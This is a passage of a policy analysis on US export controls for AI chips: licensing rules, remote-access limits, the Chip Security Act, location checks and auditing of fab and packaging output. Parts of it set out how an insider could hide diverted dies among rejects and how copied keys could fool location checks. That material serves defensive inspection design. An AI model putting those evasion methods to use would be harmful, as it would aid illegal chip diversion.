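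### When a chip needs a license

In January 2025, a chip that the plant could not clear needed a license for any destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published that February, confirmed this. Other 3A090.a chips needed a license only for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

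The worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration never enforced. The November 2026 rule formally removed it. A chip that falls under 3A090.a, by measurement or presumption, now appears to need a license mainly when it is going to a listed country. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five newly added countries if the exporter files monthly reports.

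Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau needs a license wherever it receives the chips. A Chinese company therefore needs a license to receive them at a data center in Japan, just as it would in Shanghai.

### Sending an Arizona die to Taiwan

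When TSMC ships a Blackwell die from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging, the shipment is an export under US law, even though TSMC is both the sender and the recipient. This is true even if the finished accelerator comes straight back to the United States.

A license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) covers this trade. An exception lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a license if it meets certain conditions. For ACM, the conditions are these:

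- A private company receives the chips outside D:5 and Macau.
- That company has no headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.
- The purpose is to develop, produce or store controlled chips.
- An approved or authorized designer designed any chip that falls under 3A090.a.

NVIDIA's dies meet all four conditions. ACM also covers the related technical data, so engineers in Phoenix and Taiwan can exchange files on the same product.

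The AI Diffusion Rule introduced ACM, so the exception's future became uncertain when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule kept the exception. The worldwide license requirement is gone and Taiwan is not a listed country, so sending a die there probably needs no license. ACM matters more for a die sent to a packaging plant in Malaysia, because that shipment now requires a license or an exception.

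Once Amkor's plant in Peoria, Arizona, opens, an accelerator could go from wafer to server without being exported. US export law covers shipments out of the country and movements abroad, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary delivery from Phoenix to Peoria and on to a data center in Texas.

This benefit is small, because the present rules do not seem to delay dies on their way to Taiwan, and exempting shipments from paperwork would not justify building a packaging plant. The benefit would grow if a future government brought back worldwide licensing, because American buyers of chips packaged in the United States would hardly be affected.

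### HBM has its own entry

Memory falls under 3A090.c, which BIS added in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The test is how much data a stack can move for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

Exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Macau or a country in group D:5 requires a license if the stack's bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A current stack that moves 1,200 gigabytes a second and covers about 120 square millimeters has a density of about 10, five times the threshold. The control covers Micron's stacks and, under the foreign direct product rule, those that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. A license exception covers some HBM shipments.

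Once a packaging plant has joined HBM to a processor, the control on separate memory no longer applies, and the package's legal treatment depends on the processor's performance. A plant in Arizona can therefore import HBM from South Korea without a US license and use it normally. But it needs to track loose stacks, because a surplus stack sold to a broker could eventually reach China.

A package with HBM does not qualify for the higher transistor limits of 2027 and 2029, because accelerators typically combine fast memory with advanced logic. Even a modest chip with one stack of HBM will remain limited to 30 billion transistors unless BIS approves it.

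### Sharing technology with foreign staff

Export controls also cover technical information. If a company in Arizona shows controlled information to a foreign employee, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, even though nothing has left the United States. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign for this purpose.

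For everyone else, whether a license is needed depends on the technology and the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The settings of an advanced etching process are more sensitive than instructions for loading wafers. A Taiwanese or South Korean engineer can usually receive those settings without an individual license, often under an exception that requires written assurances, while a Chinese engineer is much more likely to need a license.

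TSMC developed most of this technology in Taiwan, but US law covers the information once it is in the United States. An engineer from Tainan could therefore need an exception to read a document in Phoenix that a colleague wrote in Taiwan.

Some of the newer controls on chips and chipmaking equipment exclude deemed exports, but a 2024 control on the transistors used in 2 nm processes covers them, with allowances for people already employed. A company therefore cannot assume that the rule for its 4 nm fab also applies to a 2 nm fab at the same site. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS asked for comments on deemed exports in 2023, so further changes are possible.

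Export licensing could slow the recruitment of foreign graduates of American universities, because a license can take months. An employer can apply when it makes the job offer and, until the license is granted, give the engineer other work and keep controlled files in folders the engineer cannot open. It should base these restrictions on citizenship only as far as export law requires, because employment law forbids wider discrimination.

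### Renting chips instead of buying them

Most of the November rule's title refers to a different problem, which is that a Chinese company that cannot buy accelerators may be able to rent them over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had held that selling computing time is not an export, so a data center in Malaysia could legally serve a Chinese customer using chips barred from export to China.

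Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips are going to a data center, in any country, that will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. Data centers that work together as one system count as one. About 333 B200s reach the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000), which is fewer than five of NVIDIA's racks of 72. Companies use tens of thousands of chips to train leading models, so the rule also affects many customers with far fewer.

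Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. That is reasonable, because a model trained on a rented chip is no weaker than one trained on a chip the company owns. The rule will be harder to enforce, because a fab or packaging plant can count a chip's transistors but cannot monitor who logs in to a server two years later. This is one reason for the interest in chip registries and location checks.

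In practice, foundries have to do more to check ownership. BIS expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect control by anyone in a Country Group D:5 country. When a packaging company ships finished accelerators for a designer, their contract should state which of them does these checks.

### Selling to China without using American buyers' capacity

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell some accelerators to China. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, with a TPP of nearly 16,000 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is under both limits, while the B200 exceeds them.

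The conditions, published in the Federal Register, are meant to protect American customers from the shortage. The exporter must certify that foundry capacity will not be diverted from chips made for users in the United States with a similar or more advanced process. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. On the way, the chips pass through the United States, where they can be subject to the 25 percent chip tariff.

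The capacity condition is hard to meet honestly while TSMC's fabs are full. NVIDIA's H200 and Blackwell chips use versions of the same 4 nm process family, so in principle a wafer used for one could have been used for the other. An exporter could argue that it had booked the capacity for China separately and that American orders would not have filled it. Officials would find this hard to disprove, because it depends on what customers would have ordered if that capacity had been available to them.

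The capacity condition also focuses on the foundry, although packaging and memory have often been scarcer than wafers. An H200 uses six HBM stacks and a B200 uses eight, so 100,000 H200s sold to China would contain enough stacks for 75,000 B200s, even if American customers lost no wafers. A separate condition protects American orders for the product itself, allowing for normal lead times. The capacity condition would be clearer if it also named CoWoS capacity and HBM, since suppliers can measure both.

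The 50 percent cap is much easier to check. If American customers have received 400,000 units of a product, Chinese customers can receive up to 200,000. The cap also tightens by itself, because American buyers move on to newer chips and stop adding to the old chip's total.

### Industry's objections and BIS's reasons

BIS says that companies commenting on its earlier controls wanted more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the limits. The foundry rule's fixed transistor limit gives chipmakers a test they can cite in their defense if a customer turns out to have lied.

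Their main complaint about the November amendment concerns smaller customers. ETNews reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the packaging routes, and that closing these routes in Southeast Asia could take business from Samsung's foundry and from the South Korean OSATs on the approved list. It also reports the government's aim, which is to stop Chinese investors from using front companies in the region to order chips that look too small to be controlled.

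Both concerns seem justified. The old routes relied on the foundry or packager to report the count honestly, and most do. But a truthful count of one package reveals little about who is behind the designer or what the chips are for. Vetting the designer addresses that directly, but it also means that honest companies in the five countries must now apply to a committee in Washington, even if they design only weak chips.

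A better version would keep a packaging route open to designers in those countries but set a much lower limit, such as 10 billion transistors. Many phone and car chips would fall under it, and each would be too weak to interest anyone training large models. Companies can propose changes like this until the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

Some customers may also look for a supplier that does not need American permission. The amendment gives them no reason to choose a plant in Taiwan over one in Arizona, because the foreign direct product rule applies equally to both. A Chinese foundry might be less careful about US law, but its most advanced processes are behind TSMC's and have little spare capacity.

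BIS may also have underestimated the work involved. In January 2025 it expected the rule to produce 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. It estimated that those other submissions would take an extra 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. A foundry could hardly fill in the customer questionnaire in that time, let alone investigate a suspicious answer. BIS argues more convincingly that because very few companies can make these chips, placing the duty on foundries is cheaper than checking hundreds of designers separately. TSMC can afford a compliance department, but the cost would be a greater burden for a new OSAT with a few dozen engineers.

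The way the government wrote the November rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips. Rules written quickly in such circumstances often need correcting, and Morrison Foerster already calls some of the November rule's claims about past data center deals "contestable".

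Frequent rule changes may be a bigger problem for someone planning a plant than any single requirement. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued the foundry rule, corrected it, extended one of its deadlines and then closed two of its routes to designers in many countries. A packaging plant takes more than two years to build, which is longer than the period covering all these changes. Its owner can prepare by recording the designer, parent company, transistor count and destination for every order from the first day, because each version of the rule so far has depended on some combination of these.

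## Using fabs and packaging plants to govern AI computing power

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to observe, limit or shape AI development. Export controls are one form of it. Some researchers and lawmakers want governments to go further, by tracking each accelerator from the factory to the data center or by agreeing with other countries on how many to make. A plant that records the designer, parent company, transistor count and destination of every order already has much of the information a government would need to track AI computing power.

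Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the main argument. It is hard to stop people from copying data, algorithms or trained models, but hardware is a physical product with four properties that help a government:

- It is detectable, because training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of power.
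- It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep chips from a particular user.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can measure and verify computing power.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating several key steps.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

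### The four properties at a packaging plant

A packaging plant is a natural place to apply this argument because the processor dies and HBM are first combined there into a product with measurable performance.

Accelerators are far easier to count at the plant than to find after they ship. Amkor's site in Peoria covers 171 acres and has a public file of permits and water agreements, but accelerators can be hard to trace once they leave a plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. However, a hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

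Counting is also simple in principle. If a plant ships 50,000 B200s in a month, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, it adds 1.8 billion TPP to the world's supply. That is 150 times the threshold at which the November remote access rule applies to a data center serving Chinese companies. But the plant has to get the TPP figure from the designer, and the total doesn't show whether the accelerators will be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films.

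Excludability is less certain. A company with processor dies but no access to advanced packaging cannot finish an accelerator, so a plant that refuses an order can have a large effect, but only if the company cannot send its dies to another packager. A government that watched only packaging plants could also miss a case like Huawei's, where the deception began with an order for dies.

Concentration is packaging's clearest property. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates CoWoS, with no alternative at a similar scale or yield, and that only three companies make HBM. But some capable processors, such as the RTX Pro 6000, need neither, so inspections of CoWoS lines would miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis.

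### What a government could do there

| Measure | US legal power in early December 2026 | Access needed | Whose cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count output | Partial: foundries report on chips for authorized designers, but not for approved ones | Production and shipping records | Foundry, packager, designer |
| Keep a registry | No general registry; the Chip Security Act would allow one | Serial numbers and changes of owner | Designers, server makers, cloud companies |
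| Require security features | None in general; the same act would require them for exports | Firmware and secret keys | Mainly the designer |
| Inspect | Good for packagers that agreed to it to join BIS's approved list, otherwise by subpoena or warrant | Production lines, stores and scrap | The plant, and the host government abroad |
| Slow or halt supply | Strong for exports, weak for domestic sales | Shipping records | Allies, if plants are abroad |

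BIS could most easily improve its count by also asking for reports on approved designers. These designers include NVIDIA and AMD, so the current reports leave out most of the world's accelerators. BIS has also used the Defense Production Act to require companies to answer surveys about the chip industry, though Congress has to renew that law periodically.

A registry would list every accelerator by serial number, with its location and owner. Chipmakers commonly write a unique number into each die during testing, so much of the data a registry needs already exists. The packaging plant can record which dies went into which package, and the server maker can record which packages went into which server. Keeping the registry accurate gets harder after the first sale. If it held a million accelerators and 2 percent changed owners each year without anyone reporting it, 20,000 entries would be wrong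 after a year.

The Constitution limits inspections in the United States. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court decided that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, though they don't need the evidence of a crime that a police search requires. If a company has agreed to inspections in advance, that avoids most disputes over warrants. In Taiwan, American officials need the consent of the company and, in practice, of the Taiwanese government.

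A government could slow supply faster by acting at the packaging plant than at the fab. If officials stopped a fab from starting new wafers, those already in production would still become finished accelerators for about half a year. Stopping shipments from the packaging plant would cut supply at once, but dies would pile up and have to be guarded.

BIS can block exports of accelerators by refusing licenses, but it has no comparable power over an accelerator shipped from Peoria to a data center in Texas. The president can use the Defense Production Act to put certain orders ahead of others, but the act is poorly suited to stopping production. A general limit on domestic sales would probably need a new law.

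NVIDIA already attaches conditions to its supply of chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that the company makes neoclouds, which rent out GPUs, identify their customers before it allocates any chips. It can also take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Buyers accept these terms because accelerators are scarce. A government could require similar information as a condition of supply, but its bargaining position would weaken if the shortage ended.

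### How a location check works

The simplest way to learn where an accelerator is would be to visit it. The alternative is to have the chip answer a message over the internet. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so:

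maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but has no way to speed up the signal and make it look closer.

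Real networks are slower and less direct than this. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may be too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the water. The check also does not show who is renting the chip.

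A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. The check also depends on the keys staying secret. If somebody copied them while a test company was loading them into the chips, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of accelerators in Shanghai. Factory security therefore matters even when the check is only software.

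NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool does something similar, estimating location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30 the company said it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The records feed into BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes it a useful trial, but that is only about half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

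### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting NVIDIA processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered a longer and milder text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

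| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can detect illegal diversion |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Ways to comply | Feasible location techniques | Audits on site, statements from a trusted company, location pings or other methods |
| Registry | Commerce may record each product's location and user | The same |
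| Who must supply information for it | Holders of export licenses or other authorizations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling or shipping an exported product |
| Stronger features | Commerce must study ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips | Commerce does not have to require kill switches or changes to hardware |
| Chips in the United States | Covers only exports and movements abroad | Says that Commerce does not have to cover them |

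Under the June text, Commerce would not have to apply the security requirements to a company that fabricates chips but does not design them, so NVIDIA, not TSMC, would be responsible for the feature. Commerce could still make companies involved in manufacturing supply information for the registry. A packaging plant in Arizona might therefore have to report the serial numbers of accelerators bound for Japan, but not of those bound for Texas.

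That gap would grow as production moved to the United States. An accelerator that TSMC finishes in Taiwan for a Texas data center crosses a border, where officials can record it. One made entirely in Arizona might never appear in any government record, even though it could later be resold abroad. Congress could fix this by requiring packaging plants to file a short report on every accelerator, whatever its destination.

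The bill advanced quickly in December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the bill and two others to the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Shortly after Scott agreed, senators held a hearing where they questioned Jensen Huang, whom NVIDIA had already rehired as chief executive, about smuggling.

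The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. If the president signs the bill in December and the June deadlines still apply, Commerce would have to require the mechanisms by December 2027, a few months before Amkor expects to start production in Peoria.

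Chipmakers have objected that the technology is not ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written record of this. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement, because NVIDIA probably would not make customers use a tool that did not work at all. It is still unclear how well the tool would work if someone tried to deceive it.

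The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports without increasing smuggling. Both versions of the bill call for Commerce to consider relaxing export rules for products with the new features. Officials seem unlikely to do so, because the same defense bill would tighten restrictions on sales to China.

### Counting what a plant should produce

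Suppose that an inspector knows how many wafers went into a production line and wants to know how many accelerators should come out. With 1,000 wafers, 60 dies on each, 70 percent of them good, two dies per accelerator and a packaging yield of 90 percent:

- 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 dies
- 60,000 × 0.70 = 42,000 good dies
- 42,000 ÷ 2 = 21,000 packages started
- 21,000 × 0.90 = 18,900 finished accelerators

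If the inspector knows the die yield only to within two percentage points, the estimate could be wrong by:

60,000 × 0.02 ÷ 2 × 0.90 = 540 accelerators either way

An uncertainty of one percentage point in the packaging yield adds another 210. Even 540 B200s would sell for more than $16 million and have a combined TPP of about 19 million, well above the 12 million in the remote access rule.

Over a longer period, the effect of these errors depends on whether their direction is random or consistent. A fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month processes 120 such batches a year. If each estimate is off by 540 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the yearly total is typically off by about 5,900 (540 × √120), compared with 64,800 if every error is in the same direction. Someone diverting chips would create errors in a consistent direction, so an inspector should worry more about a small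 difference that never changes sign than about a large, intermittent one.

A thief could use this uncertainty to hide stolen dies. The line above rejects 18,000 of its 60,000 dies. If an employee marked 1,200 good dies as bad, the reported yield would fall from 70 to 68 percent, which would look like normal variation. The dies could then leave the plant as scrap.

Better records make this much harder, and companies already keep most of them to control quality and send correct bills:

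| Record | Who has it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started and shipped | Fab | Missing wafers |
| Test result for every die, by number | Fab or test company | The actual number of good dies, in place of an estimate |
| Count of dies and packages at destruction | Fab and packager | Rejected parts that left the plant |
| HBM and substrates received, used and left over | Packager and its suppliers | Packages that nobody declared |
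| Final test results by serial number | Test company | Good accelerators recorded as failures |
| Shipments and receipts | Packager and server maker | Losses on the way |

The test results for each die narrow the estimate the most, because the inspector no longer has to assume a yield. If the records haven't been falsified, the 540 shrinks to the number of clerical errors.

The memory count is a good check on the plant's declarations because it comes from other companies. To finish 540 undeclared B200s at a 90 percent yield, the plant would have to start 600 packages and use 4,800 HBM stacks, on top of the 168,000 used in declared production. Memory makers know exactly how many stacks they shipped, so a difference of 4,800 would stand out. The check does not help if someone takes the dies to another packager, so inspectors would also need the count of destroyed dies.

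Inspectors could also retest a sample of the rejects. If 1,200 good dies were still hidden among 19,200 rejected ones, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9375⁵⁰). Finding one good die would prove little, since manufacturers sometimes reject good dies even when they test honestly. An unusually high share of good dies in a larger sample would justify an investigation.

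### Do plants in the United States give Washington more control?

Fabs and packaging plants in the United States add less legal authority over chip exports than they might seem to, because the foreign direct product rule already covers what TSMC ships from Taiwan. Moving a packaging line to Arizona therefore does not give BIS a new power to refuse an export.

Making chips in the United States makes the rules easier to check. American officials can get a warrant, question employees under oath and seize records without asking another government. Whistleblowers have better access to American lawyers and may soon have a financial reason to come forward. In May the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a reward program at BIS, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*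 (2026).

A company in the United States can also sue the government. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, and the June text of the Chip Security Act would extend that exemption to its own rules. A limit on domestic sales under another law would probably lack that protection, and a judge could suspend it for months.

Inspectors at the planned U.S. plants would also see only a small part of world production, because TSMC is still expanding its packaging in Taiwan. For the rest, the U.S. government would still depend on TSMC's records and Taiwan's cooperation.

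More packaging plants would give inspectors somewhat more work and create more places where chips could go missing. TSMC now packages chips at six sites in Taiwan, and plants in Phoenix, Peoria and Rio Rancho would bring the total to nine. Still, TSMC, Amkor and Intel are all on BIS's approved list, so the added risk seems small. Packaging would spread out far more if other governments responded by paying for their own plants, outside American control.

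They might do so if they came to distrust the United States. As long as nearly all accelerators come from Taiwan, a cutoff would hurt Americans along with everyone else. Once the United States can finish its own, it could limit what allies can buy with less harm to itself, and allies can anticipate this. They also have ways to respond, because American plants need South Korean memory, Japanese substrates and Dutch printing machines. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on equipment with American ones. Governments may agree quickly under that deadline, but those that feel forced to cooperate are less likely to share production records.

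American plants have no direct effect on accelerators that Chinese companies design, fabricate and package at home. The MATCH Act is meant to slow production of those accelerators by limiting the machines available to Chinese fabs. The equipment trade is still large, with ASML expecting about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the act's rules on servicing, which would now require American permission instead of being banned completely. If the restrictions work, they will preserve some of the supply-chain concentration that compute governance depends on, but if China replaces the equipment anyway, a registry run by the United States and its allies will miss a growing share of the world's accelerators.

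### Monitoring production under an international agreement

Only an agreement that included China would cover those plants. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking chip production, three include inspections of fabs, and only two would cap the number of chips.

The most detailed treaty text is Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its Article VI would require AI chips to be monitored from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council could also limit total annual production, so that no country could build enough capacity to leave the agreement and race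 ahead. The text leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, because a chip's capabilities are hard to judge from the outside. AI chips would be easier to identify at a packaging plant, since HBM beside a large processor is easy to recognize.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how monitoring might work. Companies would document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. Inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories, partly to confirm that a plant had no more capacity than it claimed. Members of an agreement could also share a list of countries that would need a license from an international authority to receive AI chips and their major components. Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared export controls would last if a member later decided to break the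 agreement.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about seven B200s as measured by TPP. The 540 accelerators that went missing in the earlier example would be enough for about 77 clusters of that size, so a treaty with such a low limit would need records for individual dies.

### Secrecy, cost, old chips and better algorithms

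Chipmakers treat yields as trade secrets, because a customer who knew them could bargain for lower prices and a rival could learn which problems TSMC had solved. Reporting to BIS is a modest risk, since export control law limits what officials may disclose. Letting Chinese inspectors into an American plant, or American inspectors into a Chinese one, would be much riskier. Intel also works for the US armed forces and might not be free to admit foreign inspectors. Plants could give inspectors serial numbers, sealed samples and counts of destroyed parts, but keep them away from machine settings. That would protect the manufacturing process, although an inspector who knew the number of wafers could still work out the yield.

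Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a large plant. If a plant making 50,000 accelerators a month needed 50 inspectors and auditors at $300,000 a year each, monitoring would cost $15 million a year, or $25 per accelerator. Mistakes would be more expensive, since an inspection that stopped the plant for one day would delay about 1,700 accelerators, worth $50 million in sales. Small packagers would find it harder to pay for a fixed team.

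Monitoring new production does not cover accelerators already in use. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China in general and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this could be traced, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Countries would have to declare their existing stocks when they joined, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips.

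Chips made before monitoring began would become less of a problem if production kept growing. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year after monitoring began, and nobody hid any new chips, the unmonitored share would be at most half after one year and an eighth after three. But a treaty that capped or halted production would keep the old chips important, and a stricter limit on new accelerators would make a hidden stock more valuable.

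Better algorithms also make monitoring harder, because they let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators could do in three years what takes 8,000 today. The treaty would have to lower its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips would still work at lower thresholds, because monitors would follow each chip from fabrication onward. Secret fabs would become more feasible as the threshold fell, but hidden data centers would become a problem sooner, because smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. They did not examine legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, any of which could stop an agreement long before the technical limits did.
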